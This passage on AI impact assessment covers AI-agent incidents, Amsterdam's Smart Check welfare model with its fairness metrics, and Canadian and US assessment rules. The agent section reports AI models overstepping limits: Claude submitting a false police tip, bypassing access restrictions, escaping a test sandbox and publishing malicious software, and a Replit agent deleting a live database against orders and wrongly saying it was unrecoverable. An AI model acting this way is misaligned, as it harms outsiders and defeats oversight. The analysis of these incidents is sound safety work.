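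X's managers had another chance to limit the harm before they opened the function to everyone. They knew better than outsiders how many people used the network, whose photographs were on it and how replies spread. The Commission had been asking them about Grok since September. They could have kept edited pictures out of public replies, introduced the function to a small group first, or postponed it until Grok reliably refused requests for sexualised images. To see the need for these precautions, they only had to expect that some users would make such requests, not forecast how many images would result.

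## Unintended actions by AI agents during testing and use

Users asked Grok for the images that harmed others, but an AI agent can do harm that nobody asked for. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes agents as AI systems that carry out tasks by "autonomously interacting with the world", for example by shopping online or writing software.

Many of today's agents consist of a language model and the software around it, known as scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model an instruction and access to tools, such as a web browser. The model proposes an action, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. An agent asked to book a table might search for restaurants, open a booking page, fill in the form and submit it without anyone approving the individual steps.

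An impact assessment that considers only an AI agent's users will miss other people the agent affects. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad restaurant suggestion, but if an agent books the wrong table, the restaurant loses a customer. The restaurant's owner never chose the agent, may not know that one made the booking, and cannot change its settings.

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described several actions Claude had taken on other organisations' systems while the company was testing it or using it internally. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that a restriction should have blocked, and getting around limits on its own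 tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic attributed most of the actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Some persistence is useful, because an agent that gave up at every broken link would complete few tasks. But training that rewards completed tasks may encourage an agent to get past login pages as well as broken links. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

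Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact". That may well be right, but outsiders can hardly check it without knowing which organisations were involved. In September, OpenAI had also disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models.

### A false tip about a murder

The Philadelphia police run a website, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where people can submit information about open homicide cases. On 18 July 2026 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip there. Anthropic had asked it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them.

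Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes Claude's false report of a sighting. Claude wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." It left the name and contact fields blank.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*), 81 days after Claude submitted it. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

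The police still objected, saying in a statement quoted by Fortune that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must take the steps needed to prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

The spam label, which Anthropic did not control, kept the consequences small. A more detailed tip might have reached a detective, who could have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

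Claude seems to have faced no restriction in this case, so persistence doesn't explain it well. The exercise required Claude to invent tasks and then perform them, and submitting a tip is the obvious example task for a page that collects tips. A better model would have recognised that it shouldn't carry out this task. But the exercise's designers had combined made-up tasks with real websites, which was likely to produce false submissions eventually.

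### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than four incidents it had disclosed in July and September. In those incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests of how well they could find and exploit weaknesses.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner. As is normal for such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released models.

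In the incident that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public collection of software, and 15 third parties installed it. SecurityWeek reported that the model then used the package to get into a real security company's systems. The 15 parties could be affected without using Claude.

The false instruction probably made matters worse, since an agent told that nothing around it is real has less reason to be cautious. Anthropic was still concerned that the model had disregarded the possibility of harming real systems, but said that models trained since then behave considerably better in this respect.

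Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model received and did) and identified three incidents. The search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August, while preparing material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

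Even very rare mistakes matter in testing at that scale. If one transcript in ten million contained a harmful action on a real system, the collection of 481 million transcripts would contain about 48 such actions.

### Assessing the test before running it

Companies often assess a model shortly before they release it. That would have been too late to prevent the January incident, in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 entered someone else's system before its release.

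The timing was different for Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released in October 2025, nine months before the police tip, but a release assessment would have been no more useful. Assessors could have examined every customer use they expected and still missed an exercise that Anthropic ran the following summer.

An agent's effects on outsiders should therefore be assessed before it first gets access to their systems, whether or not a release is near. Uber's car posed a similar problem because it drove among pedestrians while the company was still testing it. A model evaluation normally supplies evidence for an impact assessment, but an evaluation on the live internet needs a short assessment of its own. Before the Philadelphia exercise, someone could have asked which forms Claude might submit and who would receive them.

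Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Prokerala describes a narrower measure that covers only some types of internet access.

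Cutting access prevents a repeat of the police tip in those evaluations, but it makes the tests less realistic because customers will use agents on live websites, which have odd forms and broken pages. Engineers can copy websites and stop the forms from sending anything, but they may leave out the pages that cause trouble. Cutting access during evaluations also doesn't prevent incidents when Claude is used elsewhere, including in the internal use that Anthropic's report was partly about.

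Anthropic has added a classifier, a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier should help with incidents like the four in the security tests. It might not have stopped the police tip, because the July exercise was supposed to use real web pages.

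### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a user's live database. The agent came from Replit, whose service lets people build software by describing what they want. The user, technology investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no further changes without his permission. Lemkin wrote on X that the database held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he restored it.

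Lemkin's instruction relied on the model to obey it, whereas a database enforces permissions whatever the model does. If Replit had given the agent read-only access to the live data, the same command would have produced an error message. Without the backup, Lemkin would have lost the records permanently.

Replit had built the agent around other companies' language models, so it was the deployer of those models, and it controlled the permissions and backups. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. He announced two measures, neither of which required a better model. Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and it was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risking their code.

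Backups help less when an agent's actions affect outsiders. Anthropic could not have given a detective back a wasted week. Outsiders may also take much longer to notice a problem. Lemkin was working with the agent and discovered the deletion quickly, whereas the police needed Anthropic to tell them about the tip.

Mistakes that look like normal operation generally take a long time to detect. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incidents in systems with several AI components. Crashes took an average of 12 minutes to detect, but failures where the system kept running and produced wrong results took 4.2 days. The incidents came from open-source projects and a few companies, so the averages are only a rough guide. Still, a program that checks whether an agent completed its task would probably count a submitted police tip as a success.

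### Records for an investigation

To find out why an agent did something, investigators need to know what it was told, how the system worked and what it could do. Ezell and colleagues group this information into activity logs, system details and information about tools. The table applies these categories to the two cases.

| Information | Question about the police tip | Question about the deleted database |
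|---|---|---|
| Activity logs: instructions, web pages or data received, the model's written reasoning, its actions | Did the instructions tell Claude to submit forms, or only to prepare them? | Was Lemkin's order still among the text the model received when it deleted the data? |
| System details: exact model version, standing instructions, scaffolding, recent changes | Would the same version submit the tip again? | Had a recent change affected how the agent handled such orders? |
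| Tools and permissions: what each tool could do, how the agent got access, errors | Could the browser submit a form on any website? | Why could the agent delete live data? |

The logs are the most revealing, but investigators should not take a model's written reasoning at face value, because it does not always match how the model reached its decision. Because logs can also contain private information, Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing redacted versions and keeping complete ones for investigators who ask.

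Someone has to request an agent's logs before the company deletes them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and its agreements with some customers meant it kept none. If a customer's agent had submitted the Philadelphia tip and nobody had noticed for 81 days, the logs might have been gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account, even if no incident is known.

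Public incident databases cannot fill the gap, because they rely mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in one such database, records that a misconfigured test environment led to unauthorised access and that Anthropic temporarily halted training. The entry does not include the transcripts needed to work out why the models behaved as they did.

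Anthropic commissioned METR to investigate the security incidents and gave it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. But Anthropic chose to give this access, and an organisation whose system Claude had entered could not count on the same access.

### Demands from governments

By 10 October 2026, the US government had told AI companies to secure their systems, though accounts differ on how firmly. Prokerala reports a White House "directive" prompted by Claude's actions. The Serbian report *Anthropic otkrio nove slučajeve neprimerenog ponašanja AI-ja, neki na državnim sajtovima* (2026) describes a warning from the Trump administration. Either way, a demand to secure systems does not necessarily require a company to assess each test that could affect outsiders.

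The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These reports can help regulators understand what went wrong, but a false tip that ended up in spam might not be serious enough to require one.

### When each harm became foreseeable

Anthropic could have foreseen the false tip when its staff designed the exercise. Anyone who picks web pages at random will eventually find forms for reporting crimes or claiming benefits. The staff needed to predict only that Claude would submit invented information somewhere, not which website it would reach. They could have blocked submissions or used copies of the pages.

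Anthropic and its partner could have foreseen the access to real systems in the security tests when they set up the test environment. They were about to run models trained to be capable hackers, with safeguards removed, and safety depended on the environment being offline. Trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment would have shown within minutes that it was connected to the internet. It was harder to predict how far Mythos 5 would go once connected, but they could have checked the connection without knowing that.

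Replit could have foreseen the deletion when it designed the agent's permissions, before offering the agent to customers. Software companies had long kept development work away from live databases because human programmers also delete things by mistake. Lemkin could have made his own copy of the data, but Replit sold its service to people without programming experience, many of whom would not have known they needed a copy.

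## Amsterdam's welfare model, tested at each stage and then abandoned

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications its staff should investigate. In each of the earlier cases, a company skipped a fairly easy check that would probably have revealed the danger, but Amsterdam skipped very few checks. It consulted experts and welfare recipients, tested the model for bias, corrected the bias it found, and tried the corrected model on a limited number of real applications. The trial went badly and the city abandoned the model, which makes Smart Check a useful test of what careful assessment can achieve.

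### The childcare benefits scandal

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. In 2019 the public learned that the Dutch government had been using an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the journalism group Lighthouse Reports, found that officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of fraud over six years. The accusations left families in debt and pushed some into poverty. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The algorithm was not the only cause, but Amnesty International (2023) called it discriminatory and said it had contributed.

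Other Dutch systems had failed. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life (Galdón-Clavell, *Applied and Filtered*, 2026). Rotterdam's welfare fraud model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, and the city admitted that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

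### What Smart Check was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and may pass it to an investigator. The investigator can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. An investigation can delay money that the applicant urgently needs. According to the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, who advises the city on welfare policy, said this can mean the city has "wrongly harassed people".

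Smart Check was meant to eventually replace the caseworker's first reading. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The engineers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up separate contributions from its inputs so that staff can see what raised or lowered a score. The model used 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The engineers left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal someone's ethnic background. An applicant who scored above 0.56 was a candidate for investigation.

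An employee, not the score, determined whether someone received benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, after a case was scored, one employee checked whether it deserved an investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The model learned to predict which applications city staff would judge worth investigating, and the city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose laboratory the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that members of this group commit more fraud. Suresh and Guttag's imaginary hiring model, which learned from human assessors' ratings, had the same weakness.

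### The council that said no

The city assessed Smart Check's effects on data protection and human rights, among other things, and listed the assessments in the public register. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

City staff presented the model in the autumn of 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. Its members were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they told the city to stop.

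openresearch.amsterdam, a website about the city's research, summarises their three objections. They considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud. They also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data in order to find a few irregularities, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Finally, they objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control.

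The engineers removed age and several other variables in response. That dealt with much of the first objection, but the other two applied to any version of the model, however accurate or unbiased. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because its members felt so strongly about the benefits system. He may be right, but if the people a system is meant to help reject every version of it, that is important evidence about whether to build it.

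The council had run no tests, but its objections were useful evidence because its members knew what an investigation is like for the person under suspicion. That experience is part of how severe the harm is, and it does not appear in any training record. The city's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* later called the members "expert stakeholders", but warned that some decisions will go against citizens' advice.

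Democratic control did not improve much either. Elected city council members learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had originally scheduled for the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### Four measures of fairness

The city wanted the model to work equally well for different groups, and there are many ways to measure this. The usual measures are calculated from four counts. Among the people the model flags, true positives (TP) deserve an investigation and false positives (FP) do not. Among those it does not flag, false negatives (FN) deserve one and true negatives (TN) do not. *N* is the total number of people in the group.

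Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures and the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Formula | What it tells us | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | (TP + FP) / *N* | Share of the whole group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | Share of flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
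| False positive share | FP / *N* | Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of people not worth investigating whom the model flags anyway | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes.

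The city decided to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that a needless investigation is a burden that different groups should bear equally. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it thought concerned the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

This is a reasonable choice, but it does not protect every innocent applicant equally. Let *p* be the proportion of a group that is worth investigating. Then

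false positive rate = false positive share / (1 − *p*)

The table implies that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants in these data. If the engineers had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, the false positive rate would still have been about 34% for non-Dutch applicants, against 26% for Dutch ones. An applicant who had done nothing to deserve an investigation would therefore still have been more likely to face one if they were not Dutch.

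As long as *p* differs between the groups, no model can equalise both measures unless it never flags anyone wrongly. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes slightly too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed and saying that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. But engineers usually can't close every gap, so somebody has to decide which one matters most.

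The calculation also assumes that the caseworkers' labels are correct. If caseworkers were more willing to label non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating, the difference between 47% and 60% partly reflects their bias. Three of the four measures depend on those labels, so they would not detect this bias. Statistical parity does not use the labels, but it shows only whether the model flags one group more often, not whether the difference is justified.

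### The first test and the correction

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In May 2022, two months after the Participation Council's letter, the city's analysts ran this model and found that it was strongly biased. It was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

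The city then tested its human caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do. They were biased too, but in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the engineers used reweighting, which makes some records count more than others during training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the formula for a widely used version. A record from group *s* with label *c* gets the weight

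*w* = *P*(*s*) × *P*(*c*) / *P*(*s*, *c*)

The top line is the share of records that would have both this group and this label if the two were unrelated, and the bottom line is the share that actually have both.

In an invented set of 1,000 training records, 270 of 600 Western applicants (45%) and 240 of 400 non-Western applicants (60%) are labelled "worth investigating". The formula gives each labelled record a weight of 0.85 if the applicant is non-Western and 1.13 if the applicant is Western. For records without the label, the weights are 1.23 for non-Western applicants and 0.89 for Western ones. After weighting, 51% of each group counts as worth investigating, so the model no longer learns that non-Western applicants are more suspect. Amsterdam's weights moved in the same directions.

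This worked by the city's chosen measure, since the model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it also appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But reweighting substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting increased that difference too. The city did not notice this because its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children.

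Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, warned officials that there could be more such problems. A model might treat migrants fairly overall but still discriminate against migrant women. If the engineers corrected that, it might still discriminate against migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Bias is harder to detect in smaller groups.

Ionescu and colleagues found a similar drawback in simulations. When a minority group truly had more cases of an illness, reweighting made the rates of missed cases more equal between groups, but about three quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so it didn't reveal the problem. A missed case in medicine leaves a patient untreated, whereas in a welfare check it usually spares the applicant an investigation. Reweighting a welfare model is therefore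 more likely to harm the other group, whose members the model now flags more readily.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check assessed real applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. The city's own pages give April as the starting month. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications.

This time the model was biased in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, although the city had built the model largely to reduce them. The share of investigations that found a problem was about the same as under the caseworkers.

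openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. It is hard to reconcile this with the journalists' findings on performance, which are based on counts that the city itself supplied. Lighthouse Reports also say that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

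Still, "inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias results. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men (again, invented numbers). A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it.

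Nobody has established why the bias reversed. The engineers had chosen the weights to cancel a difference between groups in old investigations. One possible explanation is that this difference was smaller among the 2023 applicants, so the weights overcorrected. Gaps between groups can change over the years, so a bias test done once, before release, may soon be out of date. In a Barcelona hiring service that Galdón-Clavell audited, the gap between men and women in shortlisting narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022.

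### Why the model flagged too many people

The rise in investigations is easier to explain. The training records all concerned people the city had already chosen to investigate, so more than half were labelled "worth investigating". Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients in general.

An example with invented rates shows why this matters. Suppose a model flags 60% of the people who are worth investigating and 20% of those who are not. If *p* is again the proportion worth investigating, the share of flags that are correct is

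0.6*p* / (0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*))

The first two columns of figures below apply this model to 1,000 people from each population. In the last column, the engineers have raised the threshold so that the model flags 40% of the people worth investigating and 3% of the others.

| | Training records | Live applicants | Live applicants, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating | 500 | 70 | 70 |
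| Correctly flagged | 300 | 42 | 28 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 186 | 28 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 18% | 50% |

The model distinguishes people worth investigating from everyone else equally well in the first two columns. Its flags are much less reliable in live use because there are far more people it can wrongly flag. Raising the threshold makes the flags much more reliable, but the model then misses 42 of the 70 people worth investigating instead of 28.

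The 7% in the example is the share of people whom caseworkers flagged. It is only a stand-in for the true proportion, because caseworkers flag some people wrongly and miss others. Still, the true proportion was almost certainly far below half.

Lighthouse Reports concludes that Amsterdam's threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations but might not have removed the new bias against women and Dutch applicants.

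The city could have foreseen the excess of flags before the pilot. Its engineers knew that the training records came from past investigations, and the city could count how many people its caseworkers normally flagged. Comparing the percentages from these two sources would have taken an afternoon. The reversal of the bias was much harder to predict, and the city probably needed something like a live trial to discover it.

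### What the journalists could check

European data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists the records of individual applicants, so the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to its knowledge, this arrangement was a first.

The arrangement required some trust, because the city could have supplied false numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with the city's internal reports. A bigger worry is that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate the original split between training and test records, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain.

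The totals were also broken down by only one characteristic at a time, such as gender or citizenship. They cannot show whether the model treated migrant women worse than other women, so de Zwart's warning remains untested.

### Did the assessment work?

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally recommended that the city end the project. He argued that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown that it needed the model enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed in April 2024 that development should not continue.

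The assessment arguably worked. The city decided in advance what it would measure, found that the model failed, and stopped after about 1,600 applications. By contrast, the national government's treatment of parents who claimed childcare benefits had gone on for six years. De Koning described the city's attitude as wanting to "see if it was going to work", and officials accepted that it had not.

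One can also say it failed, because the Participation Council had told the city to stop 20 months earlier. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, a rough figure because existing teams did most of the work, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague how the city could have hired people to contact residents personally instead. During the pilot, some applicants also faced investigations they did not deserve.

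Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said that the risk of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" her group had opposed the pilot. The pilot's results support her on that point, but they do little to show whether the whole exercise was disproportionate. Even if the model had been perfectly fair, the city would still have been processing every applicant's data to find a small number of errors, and no bias test could have determined whether that was acceptable.

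The bias tests therefore worked as designed, but the city ran them before settling whether to score welfare applicants at all. That question belonged to problem formulation, and the elected council could have debated it in a single meeting in 2022. Officials instead treated it as something that good enough test results would settle.

Abandoning the model did not remove bias from the process either. The city went back to relying on the caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said the city had avoided this uncomfortable fact. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

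### Dutch policy since the pilot

In October 2023, between the pilot and the decision to stop it, the local audit office reviewed how Amsterdam manages its algorithms and found that the city's framework adequately covered 49 of 61 relevant risks. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), the city's executive accepted all five of the office's recommendations. It promised to require its own approval for high-risk algorithms and to discuss with the city council how far the city could rule out bias. These promises go some way towards the democratic control the Participation Council had asked for.

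The city abolished the Participation Council in 2024, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam's (2025) rules for an advisory council bar former members of the Participation Council from appointment.

Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Opinion elsewhere in the country is divided. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews government systems, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions. Van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026) reports that Amnesty called in June 2026 for a complete ban on risk profiling by governments, and adds that there is strikingly little evidence that such algorithms work.

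Discrimination in Dutch benefits extends beyond Amsterdam. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the fraud unit of the national benefits agency UWV fines people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The finding came from an internal analysis that the agency's board had held since December 2025.

De Zwart had asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. Since 2022 the national benefits office has used a somewhat similar algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them a personal adviser before they fall into debt. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, most of whom the office had found through the algorithm. But in May 2025 the national audit office warned that colleagues who look for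 abuse could also read the advisers' notes. According to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), the office was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the public register.

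## What the law requires in Canada, the United States and the European Union

Amsterdam assessed Smart Check largely on its own initiative, but Canada, the US federal government and the European Union have each made some form of assessment compulsory. Canadian departments have had such a rule since April 2020, US agencies had until April 2026 to comply with theirs, and most of the EU's duties will not apply until December 2027. There is therefore some evidence about how the first two regimes work and almost none about the third.

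### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any federal system that makes an administrative decision about a client, or a related assessment. An administrative decision affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they receive a benefit. The directive applies to technology that assists a human decision-maker as well as technology that replaces one, so a department must still comply when an employee makes the final decision. It does not bind private companies, and it excludes systems still in a test environment.

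The department that wants the system assesses it with an online questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Staff complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they check that the answers still describe the system they built.

Suppose a Canadian department developed a model like Smart Check to pick out benefit applications for investigation. The maximum scores below come from the official tool, and the department's scores are invented.

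| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Benefits model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 30 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 27 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 92 |

The benefits model's raw score is 92 out of 169, or 54%, which puts it at Level III. A score of up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high) and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

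Good answers to the mitigation questions can lower the score. They are worth up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80% of those gets 15% off its raw score. In practice that means 62 points, since 61 is just short. With 62 points, the benefits model's score would fall to

92 × 0.85 = 78.2

That is 46% of the maximum, so the model would drop to Level II. The level determines what the department has to do. These are some of the requirements in the April 2023 version of the directive, which the government has since amended:

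| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | May be automated | May be automated | A human decides | A human decides |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

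A good mitigation score can remove two of the main safeguards by lowering a system from Level III to Level II. At Level III, a human would have to make the final decision on each application, and the department's most senior official would have to approve the system.

The scoring has other odd results. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could score nothing for consulting people and still get the discount. The questions about the decision and its impact together carry 60 points, about 36% of the total. A system with the worst possible answers to these questions and no other points would reach only Level II. A real system like this would score points elsewhere, but its level would depend heavily on how it handles data, which carries more points than its impact on people.

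The instructions also tell staff who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. A department that has never investigated a risk may therefore have lighter duties than one that investigated and found something. This gives departments a reason not to investigate risks, although the tool is meant to make them do so.

No score rules out a system, although the Treasury Board could presumably refuse to approve one at Level IV. The questionnaire includes questions about why the department wants to automate and whether consultation revealed any concerns, but it produces only a level and a list of duties. A department could record an objection like the one from Amsterdam's Participation Council, describe its response, and continue.

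The Government of Canada published an assessment of a model that sorts employment insurance cases so that officers can concentrate on those with a significant impact on claimants or the programme. Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the model's raw score of 30 placed it at Level I, at the lower end of the scale. It did not need a peer review or a notice to claimants, though the department listed random manual checks among its safeguards.

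Departments must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. For older systems, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that departments need a new assessment after a significant modification. Departments must also publish the final results on a government website, which is more disclosure than the United States or the European Union requires.

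The directive is vaguer about the consequences of non-compliance. The Treasury Board may take any measure it considers appropriate, as long as the Financial Administration Act allows it. The directive requires departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision, but it does not set out how they might challenge a missing or careless assessment.

### What Canada has published

In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first register of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, and noted that few had a completed impact assessment. It also cites a tracking project at Western University that found publicly available government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

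The other 96% did not necessarily break the rules. The directive does not cover every automated tool, and 86% of the systems in the federal register are for government employees, often for tasks such as translation or searching documents. About 44% were still in development, and a system does not need a published assessment until it goes into production. To measure compliance, researchers would first have to establish which systems needed an assessment.

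Some of the gaps concern systems that plainly affect people. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods, but Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the register about how officers review or interpret its results. Chinook, which immigration officials have used in processing visa applications, does not appear in the register under that name.

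### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, sets the rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety.

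The words "principal basis" make the American rule narrower than the Canadian one, which also covers systems that only assist a decision. An American agency can argue that a score is just one of several things an employee considers. That argument would be weak for a tool like the care-management score, because doctors' judgement barely changed which patients got help. But an agency that has never compared the scores with the decisions might believe it.

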